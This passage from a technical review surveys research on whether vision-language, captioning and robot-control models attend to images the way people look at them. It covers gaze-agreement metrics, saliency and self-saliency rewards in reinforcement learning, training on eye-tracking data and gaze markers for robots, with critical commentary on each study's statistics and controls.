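Christian and colleagues trained four captioning models on the same data to examine how a model's design affects its agreement with people. Each model combined an encoder, which turns the picture into vectors, with a decoder, which attends to those vectors while writing the caption. The encoder was either a convolutional network (CNN) or a vision transformer (ViT), and the decoder was either a transformer or an LSTM, an older recurrent design.

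The researchers compared the models with 49 people on 200 photographs. Some participants described the whole scene, and others said what a person in the picture was paying attention to. The table gives each map's agreement with human gaze as a percentage of the human ceiling. The last two columns remove the agreement that could be explained by a general map of where people look, which is mostly the centre. The table also includes two large models, Molmo and Qwen3.5, and two maps made without a captioning model.

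| Map | Scene | Person's attention | Scene, centre removed | Person's attention, centre removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN with LSTM | 89 | 89 | 54 | 68 |
| ViT with LSTM | 83 | 81 | 63 | 66 |
| CNN with transformer | 61 | 74 | 48 | 54 |
| ViT with transformer | 48 | 57 | 36 | 52 |
| Molmo 7B | 94 | 86 | 89 | 78 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 66 | 76 | 32 | 54 |
| General gaze map | 94 | 74 | −3 | −2 |
| Outlines of people | 80 | 98 | 72 | 92 |

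When people described the scene, the general gaze map matched their gaze more closely than any of the four trained models did. In the other task, outlining everyone in the picture came within 2 percent of the ceiling. A model can therefore match human gaze closely without identifying who is looking at what.

After correcting for centre bias, Molmo's attention was clearly closer to people's than that of the CNN with an LSTM, especially when describing scenes. Before the correction, the two models seemed to match people about equally well, even though the CNN with an LSTM has about 63 million parameters and Molmo has 7 billion.

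The models with LSTM decoders also show that rank correlation can miss large differences in how concentrated attention is. Their attention was spread almost evenly over 195 of the 196 patches, whereas human gaze was concentrated on the equivalent of about 18 to 26. The transformer decoders concentrated their attention more, on about 91 to 148 patches, but matched the location of people's gaze less well. Blurring raised every model's score, which again suggests that the measure favours smooth maps. The LSTM decoders still scored higher than the transformer decoders on five other measures, and also when each map was given its best amount of blur.

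For models with several attention heads, Christian and colleagues reported the score of the single head that best matched people. Molmo's score therefore shows that one of its 784 heads behaves rather like human gaze, but not that its captions depend on that head. The researchers also did not compare alignment with caption quality, so the results don't show whether more human-like models described the pictures better.

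### Attention to the correct option

In *Mind's Eye*, Sinha, Kanade and colleagues (2026) compared attention with correctness. They built eight kinds of multiple-choice visual puzzle, such as mentally rotating a shape or folding paper. People averaged about 80 percent, while every model tested, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5, scored below 50 percent. Newer models have since replaced those tested.

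In one study, researchers measured the share of a model's attention on the correct option as it wrote out its reasoning for 200 puzzles. Nobody marked the options' locations by hand, because each puzzle's layout determines them. Attention to the correct option correlated with answering correctly at 0.34, which rose to 0.41 after correcting for image positions that attract attention regardless of their content.

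When the model answered correctly, the correct option received 0.24 of its attention and the other options averaged 0.16. When it answered incorrectly, its chosen option received 0.18 and the correct one 0.17. This is evidence against the idea that attention merely follows a decision already made, since the model would then have favoured its chosen option in both cases.

Sinha and colleagues report that accuracy was only 35.7 percent in the quarter of puzzles where the correct option received the most attention. They conclude that attending to the right place is necessary but not sufficient. The figure is doubtful because it is below the model's overall accuracy of 43.5 percent (87 of 200 puzzles), which hardly fits a positive correlation between attention and accuracy. If attention scores follow a roughly normal distribution, a correlation of 0.34 implies about 66 percent accuracy in that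 quarter, which is still below the human average, but by much less.

The word "necessary" is also too strong, since the researchers did not remove attention from the correct option to see whether the model failed. Combining different puzzles may have inflated the correlation. Two of the eight kinds of puzzle have six options instead of four, which lowers both the chance of guessing correctly and the share of attention each option is likely to receive. The comparison between options within the same puzzle avoids this problem.

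### Attention to the sentences that decide a story

Human-like attention can also emerge when training doesn't target it. In *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on stories that test theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe or want. In a typical story, one character moves an object after another has left the room, and the model must say where the absent character thinks it is. They used reinforcement learning, rewarding the model for correct answers and for writing its reasoning in the required format, but not for its attention.

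Three doctoral students marked the smallest set of sentences that determined the answer in each of 100 stories, and the researchers kept the sentences that at least two students had chosen. They ranked each story's sentences by the attention they received in the model's last layer as it wrote its reasoning and answer. In 89 percent of the stories, the top three sentences included every kept sentence or, if more than three had been kept, all three were kept sentences.

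That is far more than chance would produce. In a ten-sentence story, three random sentences would include a single marked sentence 30 percent of the time and both of two marked sentences about 7 percent of the time. For the model before training and for versions trained in other ways, Zhong and colleagues give no matching figure, only example heat maps, which look more diffuse. The increase due to training is therefore unknown. The model may also attend to a sentence because it is restating that sentence in its reasoning.

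Edited stories provide more direct evidence about what the model relied on. The researchers changed a decisive detail, such as "like" to "dislike", so that the correct answer changed too. On OpenToM, one of their two datasets, the reinforcement-trained model's accuracy fell from 89.1 to 81.2 percent. A model trained only on the correct answers fell from 83.1 to 66.0 percent. From these figures one can calculate the smallest possible share of originally correct answers that were also correct after the edit:

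(accuracy before + accuracy after − 1) ÷ accuracy before

This gives at least 79 percent for the reinforcement-trained model and 59 percent for the other.

### Difficulty, ability and cause

Difficulty alone could produce a correlation between human-like attention and correct answers, as with the attribution maps that Ying and colleagues studied. Suppose a test has 100 easy and 100 hard questions. A model's attention is human-like on 80 percent of the easy questions and 20 percent of the hard ones, and it answers 90 percent of the easy questions and 40 percent of the hard ones correctly. Within each group, human-like attention and correctness are independent. The difference in difficulty still produces a 30-point gap overall, with the model right 80 percent of the time when its attention is human-like and 50 percent of the time when it isn't.

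A model that recognises a bus is more likely both to attend to it and to answer questions about it correctly, so better attention may be a result of better understanding. This may also be true of people. Chen and colleagues found that participants who answered correctly had looked more at the relevant objects. On steps that ask for an attribute such as colour, their attention score was 4.17, compared with 2.03 for those who answered wrongly. Most of the questions received both right and wrong answers, so difficulty probably doesn't explain the whole gap, but participants may have looked longer at an object because they had realised that it mattered.

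In the models that Chen and colleagues tested, the correlation between attention to relevant objects and correct answers ranged from −0.17 to 0.33, depending on the reasoning step and the type of attention. Some models answered correctly without attending to the right object because the answer was common or because another object had the same attribute. Others attended to the right object, a policeman in one example, but failed to recognise it.

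If human-like attention has correlated with correct answers on similar questions, it can help predict whether a new answer is correct, and its absence may be a reason to check that answer. Such correlations can also suggest which parts of the input to test. They cannot be used to predict what would happen if someone changed the attention.

Chen and colleagues tested whether attention affects a trained question-answering model's answers by replacing its attention weights. Random weights lowered accuracy by 7.39 points, and weights on the objects needed to answer the question raised it by 8.00 points. Attention therefore affected the answers, but the model normally got about half of such questions wrong, so most of its errors would remain even with ideal attention.

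The result may not carry over to large transformers. Attention in the older model controlled which objects' information reached the later layers, whereas information in a large transformer can reach the answer by many routes. Sinha and colleagues disabled individual attention heads in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and found none whose removal clearly lowered its performance on the puzzles.

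## Attention and gaze supervision in vision-language models

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and answers in text, often after writing out its reasoning. Engineers can supervise that reasoning as well as the answer, either by rewarding the model for using the right part of the image while it reasons or by training it to write down the locations people looked at.

Several of these methods use reinforcement learning. The model writes several responses to the same question, a program scores each one, and training makes the higher-scoring responses more likely.

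### Adding a saliency reward to the answer reward

Gong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Saliency-R1*, used 8,080 questions about pictures, each with a human-drawn box around the region needed for the answer. The model writes eight responses to each question, and each response receives a total reward:

reward = accuracy + format + saliency

The accuracy reward is 1 if another language model judges the answer correct, and the format reward is 1 if the reasoning and answer follow the required layout. The saliency reward is the share of the response's attribution map that falls inside the box. Suppose the question is about the colour of a cow's ear tag. A correct response with 40 percent of its map on the tag scores 2.4, a correct response with 10 percent there scores 2.1, and a wrong response with 50 percent there scores 1.5.

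Training then subtracts the group's average reward from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. If all eight responses are correct and properly formatted, their scores differ only in the saliency reward, and the division magnifies even small differences between their maps.

An explanation loss changes the parameters directly to improve the map. The reward is instead a fixed number assigned to a finished response, and training only makes the words of high-scoring responses more likely, so the model's attention to the picture changes as a side effect.

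Gong and colleagues designed their map to account for the value vectors, which attention weights ignore. For each image patch, they multiply the attention weight by the value vector's effect on the score of the word being generated, then sum the results over all heads and layers. In a deletion test on picture captions, they removed the 5 percent of pixels that each map ranked highest. The model's score for its own caption, scaled so that the full picture gives 100 and a blank one gives 0, fell to 71 with their map and to 84 with raw attention, so their map better identified the pixels the caption depended on.

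The map also traces information through the reasoning by multiplying weights. If a word in the reasoning gives a patch a weight of 0.3, and a word in the answer gives that reasoning word a weight of 0.5, the patch gets a weight of 0.15 for the answer. The map omits information that goes directly from the picture to the answer, and the reward is only a share of what the map includes. A response could therefore take most of its information directly from the picture and still earn a high reward if the little that passes through the reasoning comes from inside the box, although Gong and colleagues expected responses that bypass the reasoning to score low.

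The table gives the average score across nine benchmarks for each version of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, calculated from the published results. All versions began with the same supervised training on written reasoning.

| Reward in reinforcement learning | Average score |
|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 66.0 |
| Accuracy and format | 67.1 |
| Accuracy, format and saliency traced through the reasoning | 68.6 |
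| The same, with plain attention as the map | 67.8 |
| The same, with a map for the reasoning words only | 66.6 |
| The same, with a map for the answer words only | 66.6 |
| Saliency only | 68.0 |

The saliency reward raised the average score across nine benchmarks by 1.5 points. More than half of that gain came from one benchmark, SalBench, in which the model must find the odd one out among similar objects. The SalBench score rose from 56.5 to 63.7, while the average gain on the other eight benchmarks was about 0.8 points. Two of the alternative maps did worse than no saliency reward, so the benefit depends on the choice of map.

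Training on saliency alone worked surprisingly well, given that it never rewarded a correct answer. The boxes may have taught the model where to find evidence, but Gong and colleagues did not train with random boxes for comparison. In earlier work on visual question answering, random annotations had produced the same gains as human ones. The saliency reward improved the maps only moderately, raising the share inside the boxes from 25.3 to 30.1 percent.

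### Taking the target from the model's own reasoning

A box drawn in advance assumes that there is one right place to look. Berger, Chechik and Dalal (2026), in *Look Where You Say You're Looking*, argue that a model might reach the correct answer by another route, and that a fixed box would penalise it for doing so. In their method, Self-Saliency, the target depends on what the model has just written:

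1. A program splits the reasoning into sentences, and a classifier keeps those that describe something in the picture, such as "there is a red car on the left".
2. A separate model, Grounding DINO, draws boxes around the objects that each sentence mentions.
3. The method averages the attention that two selected heads give to each image patch while the model writes the sentence.
4. The sentence's score is the average attention inside the boxes divided by the highest attention on any patch of the picture.

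If patches inside the boxes receive an average attention of 0.02 and the most attended patch receives 0.05, the score is 0.4. Berger and colleagues average the scores over all such sentences to get the saliency reward, which they add to rewards for accuracy and format. They compared all the heads in the model and chose the two whose scores correlated best with correct answers. The classifier and Grounding DINO are needed only during training.

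They tested the method on 25 benchmarks because earlier papers had each reported a different small selection. They also reran three other methods, Saliency-R1, EASE and VGA, on the same model, Qwen3-VL with 8 billion parameters. EASE also trains attention towards boxes, which in its original form are based on the phrases GPT picks out as relevant to a question. VGA needs no training and steers attention towards image patches that match the objects named in the question.

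| Method | Average score | Benchmarks won |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 61.1 | 4 |
| VGA | 61.2 | 3 |
| Supervised training on written reasoning | 62.7 | 0 |
| EASE | 62.9 | 0 |
| Reinforcement learning without a saliency reward | 63.5 | 3 |
| Saliency-R1, retrained | 63.6 | 6 |
| Self-Saliency | 64.3 | 9 |

When Berger and colleagues retrained Saliency-R1, its human-drawn boxes improved on ordinary reinforcement learning by only 0.1 points. Part of the difference from the original result comes from the wider choice of benchmarks, since the retrained model lost more than three points on two sets of mathematics problems. But even on eight benchmarks that both papers report as percentages, the gain was about 0.5 points, compared with 1.5 in the original study. Berger and colleagues also tuned the weight of the reward in their own method, Self-Saliency, but kept the original weight for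 Saliency-R1, which gave Self-Saliency some advantage.

EASE's score is harder to interpret. Its developers had not released their boxes, so Berger and colleagues used those from Saliency-R1 and trained EASE in its own software framework. EASE scored 2.5 points higher on natural-image benchmarks than a baseline trained in that framework. But the baseline scored slightly lower than the model it started from, so part of EASE's gain came from avoiding that drop.

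Self-Saliency's average score is 0.8 points higher than that of ordinary reinforcement learning. This lead is small but probably not due to chance in the choice of benchmark questions, since the published standard errors imply an uncertainty of about 0.3 points in each average. The standard errors do not cover variation between training runs, which could be larger. Scores rose on 16 of the 25 benchmarks and fell on 9. The largest gains were on SalBench (59.8 to 64.7) and MathVision, a set of mathematics problems with diagrams (37.5 to 41.5). On HallusionBench, which uses misleading pictures and visual illusions, Self-Saliency scored 55.7, the lowest of all seven methods.

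The result also depends on the divisor in the formula. When Berger and colleagues divided by the average attention over the picture instead of the maximum, the average score was 63.2, slightly below the score for training without a saliency reward.

### Changes in the text and changes in attention

A model can raise its Self-Saliency reward by attending more to the objects it mentions or by mentioning objects it already attends to. To separate these, Berger and colleagues compared the model's behavior on 100 held-out questions before and after reinforcement learning.

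The responses shrank from an average of 230 tokens to 150, and their sentences referred to larger regions of the picture. To hold the text constant, the researchers collected the 100 responses that each version of the model had written, ran all 200 through both versions, and measured each version's attention as it processed the same words.

With identical text, 46.2 percent of the two rewarded heads' attention to the picture fell inside the boxes both before and after training. Across all heads in the same layer, the share rose from 61.2 to 62.1 percent, a very small but statistically significant change. The higher reward therefore came mainly from changes in what the model wrote, as one would expect when a reward acts on the words of a response and affects attention only indirectly.

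Changing the text may still be useful, because a model that describes what it is attending to may make fewer unsupported statements. Self-Saliency raised average accuracy, but the experiment provides little evidence that the gain came from better attention, at least in the heads that training rewarded.

Berger and colleagues also considered the simpler explanation that any reward that pulled attention away from the corners might help, whether or not it was related to the reasoning. Vision-language models tend to put a lot of attention on the edges of a picture, while people's boxes lie mostly towards the middle. In the original Qwen3-VL, the patches along the border received 1.2 times as much attention as they would if it were spread evenly, and the top left corner received 6.6 times as much.

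To check this, they trained one model with a fixed rectangle in the centre of every picture as the target. Its average was 63.4, about the same as the 63.5 without a saliency reward. Another model, whose boxes marked the objects named in the question, reached 63.3. So the gain required targets that followed the reasoning. In both controls, however, the model could not move the target by writing about something else, and Self-Saliency's advantage may come from its ability to do so. Boxes from a different response would have been a useful further control, because they would keep the targets varied but remove their connection with the text.

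### Six ways to use human gaze

Eye-tracking provides another kind of target, one that follows a person's search step by step. Sarch and colleagues used 7,109 trials from 58 people, covering charts, counting and visual search. They trained models on 6,411 of the trials and kept the other 698 for testing.

One approach trains Qwen3-VL to write a pair of coordinates beside each step of its reasoning, showing which part of the picture the step refers to. It does not supervise attention weights. To produce training examples, a much larger Qwen model was given the picture, the question and usually a list of the places where a person had looked, but not the correct answer. It wrote up to 25 solutions with coordinates. Solutions that were wrong, repetitive or contradictory were discarded, and Qwen3-VL was trained on the rest.

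Sarch and colleagues compared six ways to use the gaze data:

- No gaze: the larger model received no list of fixations.
- Raw gaze: the training text consisted of the fixations in order, mixed with what the participant had said aloud.
- Every fixation: the larger model wrote a reasoning step for each one.
- Shuffled gaze: the procedure was the same, but the fixations came from a different trial.
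- Selected fixations: the larger model could leave fixations out but could not add other locations.
- Flexible guide: it could leave fixations out, add locations of its own and overrule the gaze data.

The table gives average accuracy in percent on six benchmarks. Gaze agreement measures how well the model's coordinates predict where people looked, in bits per fixation. A score of 0 means the predictions are no better than a uniform guess over the picture, and each additional bit doubles the typical probability assigned to a human fixation. Agreement between two halves of the human data was 1.97 bits.

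| Use of gaze | Accuracy, supervised training | Gaze agreement | Accuracy after reinforcement learning | Gaze agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gaze | 64.2 | 0.71 | 68.8 | 0.99 |
| Raw gaze | 50.2 | 0.96 | 63.3 | 1.02 |
| Every fixation | 55.9 | 1.04 | 65.3 | 1.03 |
| Shuffled gaze | 55.8 | 0.01 | – | – |
| Selected fixations | 62.8 | 0.82 | 67.3 | 0.99 |
| Flexible guide | 65.3 | 0.84 | 68.8 | 1.15 |

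After supervised training, the attention of the model trained to account for every fixation matched people's gaze most closely. Training on real gaze made the model's attention much more human-like, but its accuracy was no higher than with gaze from unrelated trials. The original Qwen3-VL scored 55.5.

Some of the other gaps in the table reflect differences in procedure as well as in gaze. When the larger model used every fixation, shuffled gaze or selected fixations, it described each location, judged its relevance and then wrote the reasoning. Without gaze, or with gaze as a flexible guide, it wrote the reasoning in a single step. The difference between 55.9 and 64.2 percent therefore combines both effects.

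The flexible guide and the version without gaze do share a procedure, and in that comparison gaze raised accuracy by 1.1 points. Most of the gain came from visual search, where accuracy rose from 49.9 to 52.9 percent, while accuracy on charts fell slightly. Sarch and colleagues also trained a flexible-guide model on shuffled gaze, and it reached 63.4 percent. Correct gaze therefore gave accuracy 1.9 points higher than shuffled gaze, but part of that gap arose because shuffled gaze lowered accuracy. The drop was probably small because the larger model's instructions included the sentence "If the fixation information and the visible image disagree, trust the image."

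Reinforcement learning on more than 117,000 questions then removed the advantage. Training rewarded correct answers and the required format and did not use gaze. The flexible guide and the version without gaze both finished at 68.8 percent. Agreement with human gaze rose in both, even in the model that had never trained on gaze, where it went from 0.71 to 0.99 bits. Some human-like searching therefore develops because it helps to answer the questions.

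After reinforcement learning, the flexible-guide model's reasoning still matched the picture more often than the reasoning of the model without gaze did. Sarch and colleagues had GPT-6.1 check one randomly chosen coordinate, and the claim beside it, in each response to 1,500 questions. The claim was true and the coordinate was on or near the right object in 74.9 percent of responses from the flexible-guide model and 70.5 percent from the model without gaze. Two people who judged 100 of the outputs agreed with GPT-6.1 on 84 and 86 percent of them.

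This helps anyone who has to check a model's reasoning against the picture. It does not show that the model's answers depend more on the stated evidence. Testing that would require altered pictures.

### Why copying every fixation hurt

The versions with every fixation and with selected fixations give the clearest evidence that copying did harm, because they used the same three-stage procedure. Leaving out some fixations raised accuracy from 55.9 to 62.8 percent. Sarch and colleagues found the same ranking with two other models, Gemma 3 and MiMo-VL. In both, the version with selected fixations scored four to five points higher than the version with every fixation, and the flexible guide scored about two points higher still.

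People look back at things partly because they can't hold a whole picture in memory, and a second glance takes a fraction of a second. When a model has to write a sentence for each glance, it fills its reasoning with repeated checks it doesn't need, since it can still attend to the earlier text and the whole picture. After reinforcement learning, the share of responses that re-examined earlier observations was 54.8 percentage points higher for the model trained on every fixation than for the original. Sarch and colleagues report that this re-examination often led to confusion and repeated loops.

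Supervised training on every fixation hurt counting the most. On CountQA, a difficult set of counting questions, it gave 22.8 percent accuracy, compared with 40.5 percent without gaze and 41.8 percent with the flexible guide. A likely reason is that a person who looks at the same apple twice knows it is the same apple, while a model that has written two separate steps about it may count it twice.

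Gaze can also miss evidence, because people notice things in their peripheral vision. The flexible guide let the larger model fill such gaps. This guide beat the version with selected fixations by 2.5 points, although the change from three stages to one may account for some of the gain.

The flexible guide changed how the model worked as well as where it looked. With the guide, the model divided tasks into steps and used landmarks to navigate the picture more often than the original model did, and it checked finished results slightly less often. The model without gaze instead tended to reach an answer early, and the share of responses in which it then checked the result rose by 25.7 points. Both strategies led to the same accuracy.

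### Gaze markers for robots

Gaze is more directly useful in robot control, because people look at an object shortly before they reach for it. A vision-language-action model turns camera images and an instruction into movements of a robot's arms. Engineers usually adapt it to a new task with recordings of a person operating the robot. These recordings contain an action for every moment but only one instruction for the whole task, so they don't mark which object matters at a given time.

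In *Gaze Prompts*, Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of operators controlling a two-armed robot through a virtual-reality headset. They collected 200 demonstrations of each of six tasks and drew a small cross on the robot's camera image wherever the operator was looking. They then trained the model, π0, on the marked images. No one wears the headset at deployment, so a small separate network predicts where an operator would look and draws the cross there.

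They compared this with ordinary training and with training that adds an attention loss. The loss is a KL divergence that penalises differences between the model's attention and the recorded gaze, and it leaves the image unchanged. The table gives the percentage of 50 attempts that succeeded.

| Task | Ordinary training | Attention loss | Gaze marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack bowls of the named colour | 38 | 60 | 72 |
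| Stack cubes in order | 30 | 44 | 52 |
| Clear a table | 16 | 8 | 44 |
| Fold a towel | 42 | 20 | 44 |
| Put a paper roll on a spindle | 18 | 44 | 72 |
| Catch a rolling ball | 14 | 24 | 52 |
| Average | 26.3 | 33.3 | 56.0 |

The marker did better than the attention loss on every task. The attention loss did better than ordinary training on four tasks but worse on the two longest. Zhou and colleagues kept its weight, λ, at the value from an earlier paper that used artificial gaze data, so a better value might have improved these results. They also trained each model only once.

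To test the marker's contribution at deployment, they removed it from the bowl-stacking model's images after training. Success fell from 72 to 58 percent, close to the 60 percent achieved with the attention loss. This suggests that training with the marker had a lasting benefit and that keeping the marker at deployment added to it. With 50 attempts each, though, the drop could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.2). Part of it may also come from the model not having trained on images without the marker.

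The marker's advantage held when the surroundings changed. When Zhou and colleagues removed the green backdrop present in all the recordings, success at stacking bowls fell from 38 to 22 percent with ordinary training, but only from 72 to 66 percent with the marker. When they added unfamiliar objects to the table, success was 40 percent with ordinary training and 68 percent with the marker.

The ball-catching task included a control with random markers, which most of the work on vision-language models lacks. Zhou and colleagues trained a separate model for each kind of marker.

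| Position of the marker | Success (percent) |
|---|---|
| Predicted human gaze | 52 |
| Calculated future position of the ball | 38 |
| Current position of the ball | 12 |
| Random | 10 |
| No marker | 14 |

A cross in a random place did not help, so the gain depended on the marker's position. Marking the ball itself did not help either, although the program that located it was accurate 94.5 percent of the time. In the demonstrations, operators looked at where they would meet the ball, on average about 0.95 seconds before they began to move their arm. The marker helped by showing where the ball would be, which a mask over the relevant object would not have shown. Calculating the ball's path gave much of the same benefit, and the gap between 52 and 38 percent could be due to chance.

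The marker changes the model's input at every moment, so it resembles steering more than an explanation loss. It depends on the network that predicts gaze, and a wrong prediction could direct the robot to the wrong object. All the results come from one robot, and only the bowl task had more than one instruction.

### Relevance labels from a model

In *RAFT*, Grover, Kolobov and Shah (2026) also tried to help robots cope with changed surroundings, but used no human gaze or markings. They had Gemini 3.1 Pro label the images from their demonstrations with boxes around the relevant objects, points to grasp, paths of movement and short written explanations. They first trained the robot's model to produce these labels, changing only a small set of added parameters called an adapter. They then froze the adapter and trained most of the rest of the model on the demonstrated movements.

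A real robot trained this way on 50 demonstrations of picking up a toy and placing it in a bowl succeeded in 75.0 percent of trials (51 of 68) with new object colours, added clutter or a different tabletop. With ordinary training, it succeeded in 27.9 percent (19 of 68), a difference far too large to be due to chance. In the familiar setup, the two methods were almost equal, at 63 and 60 percent.

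The gains were smaller in simulation, where the average success rate rose from 80 to 83 percent for picking and placing and from 29 to 39 percent for opening a drawer. Grover and colleagues tried six formats for the labels and used a different one for each simulated task, which may have slightly inflated these results.

The order of training mattered more than the labels. In the simulated pick-and-place task, training on labels and movements at the same time gave only 63 percent success, well below ordinary training. Training in two stages, with the adapter left free to change in the second, gave 74 percent. Learning the movements apparently overwrote what the model had learned about relevance unless the researchers protected it.

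Attention changed even though no part of the training acted on attention weights. In one middle layer, the labelled regions received 3.2 to 3.4 times as much attention as expected from their area, compared with 1.9 to 2.1 times after ordinary training. The object's identity was also easier to read from the model's later layers. Learning what matters in a scene can thus increase attention to relevant regions, though Grover and colleagues did not test whether the extra attention made the robot more reliable.

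Because the labels came from Gemini, the gains can't be credited to human judgments of relevance. They may reflect general knowledge about objects and space that the smaller model learned from the larger one. Training the adapter on labels from the wrong images would help tell these explanations apart, as the random markers did for gaze.
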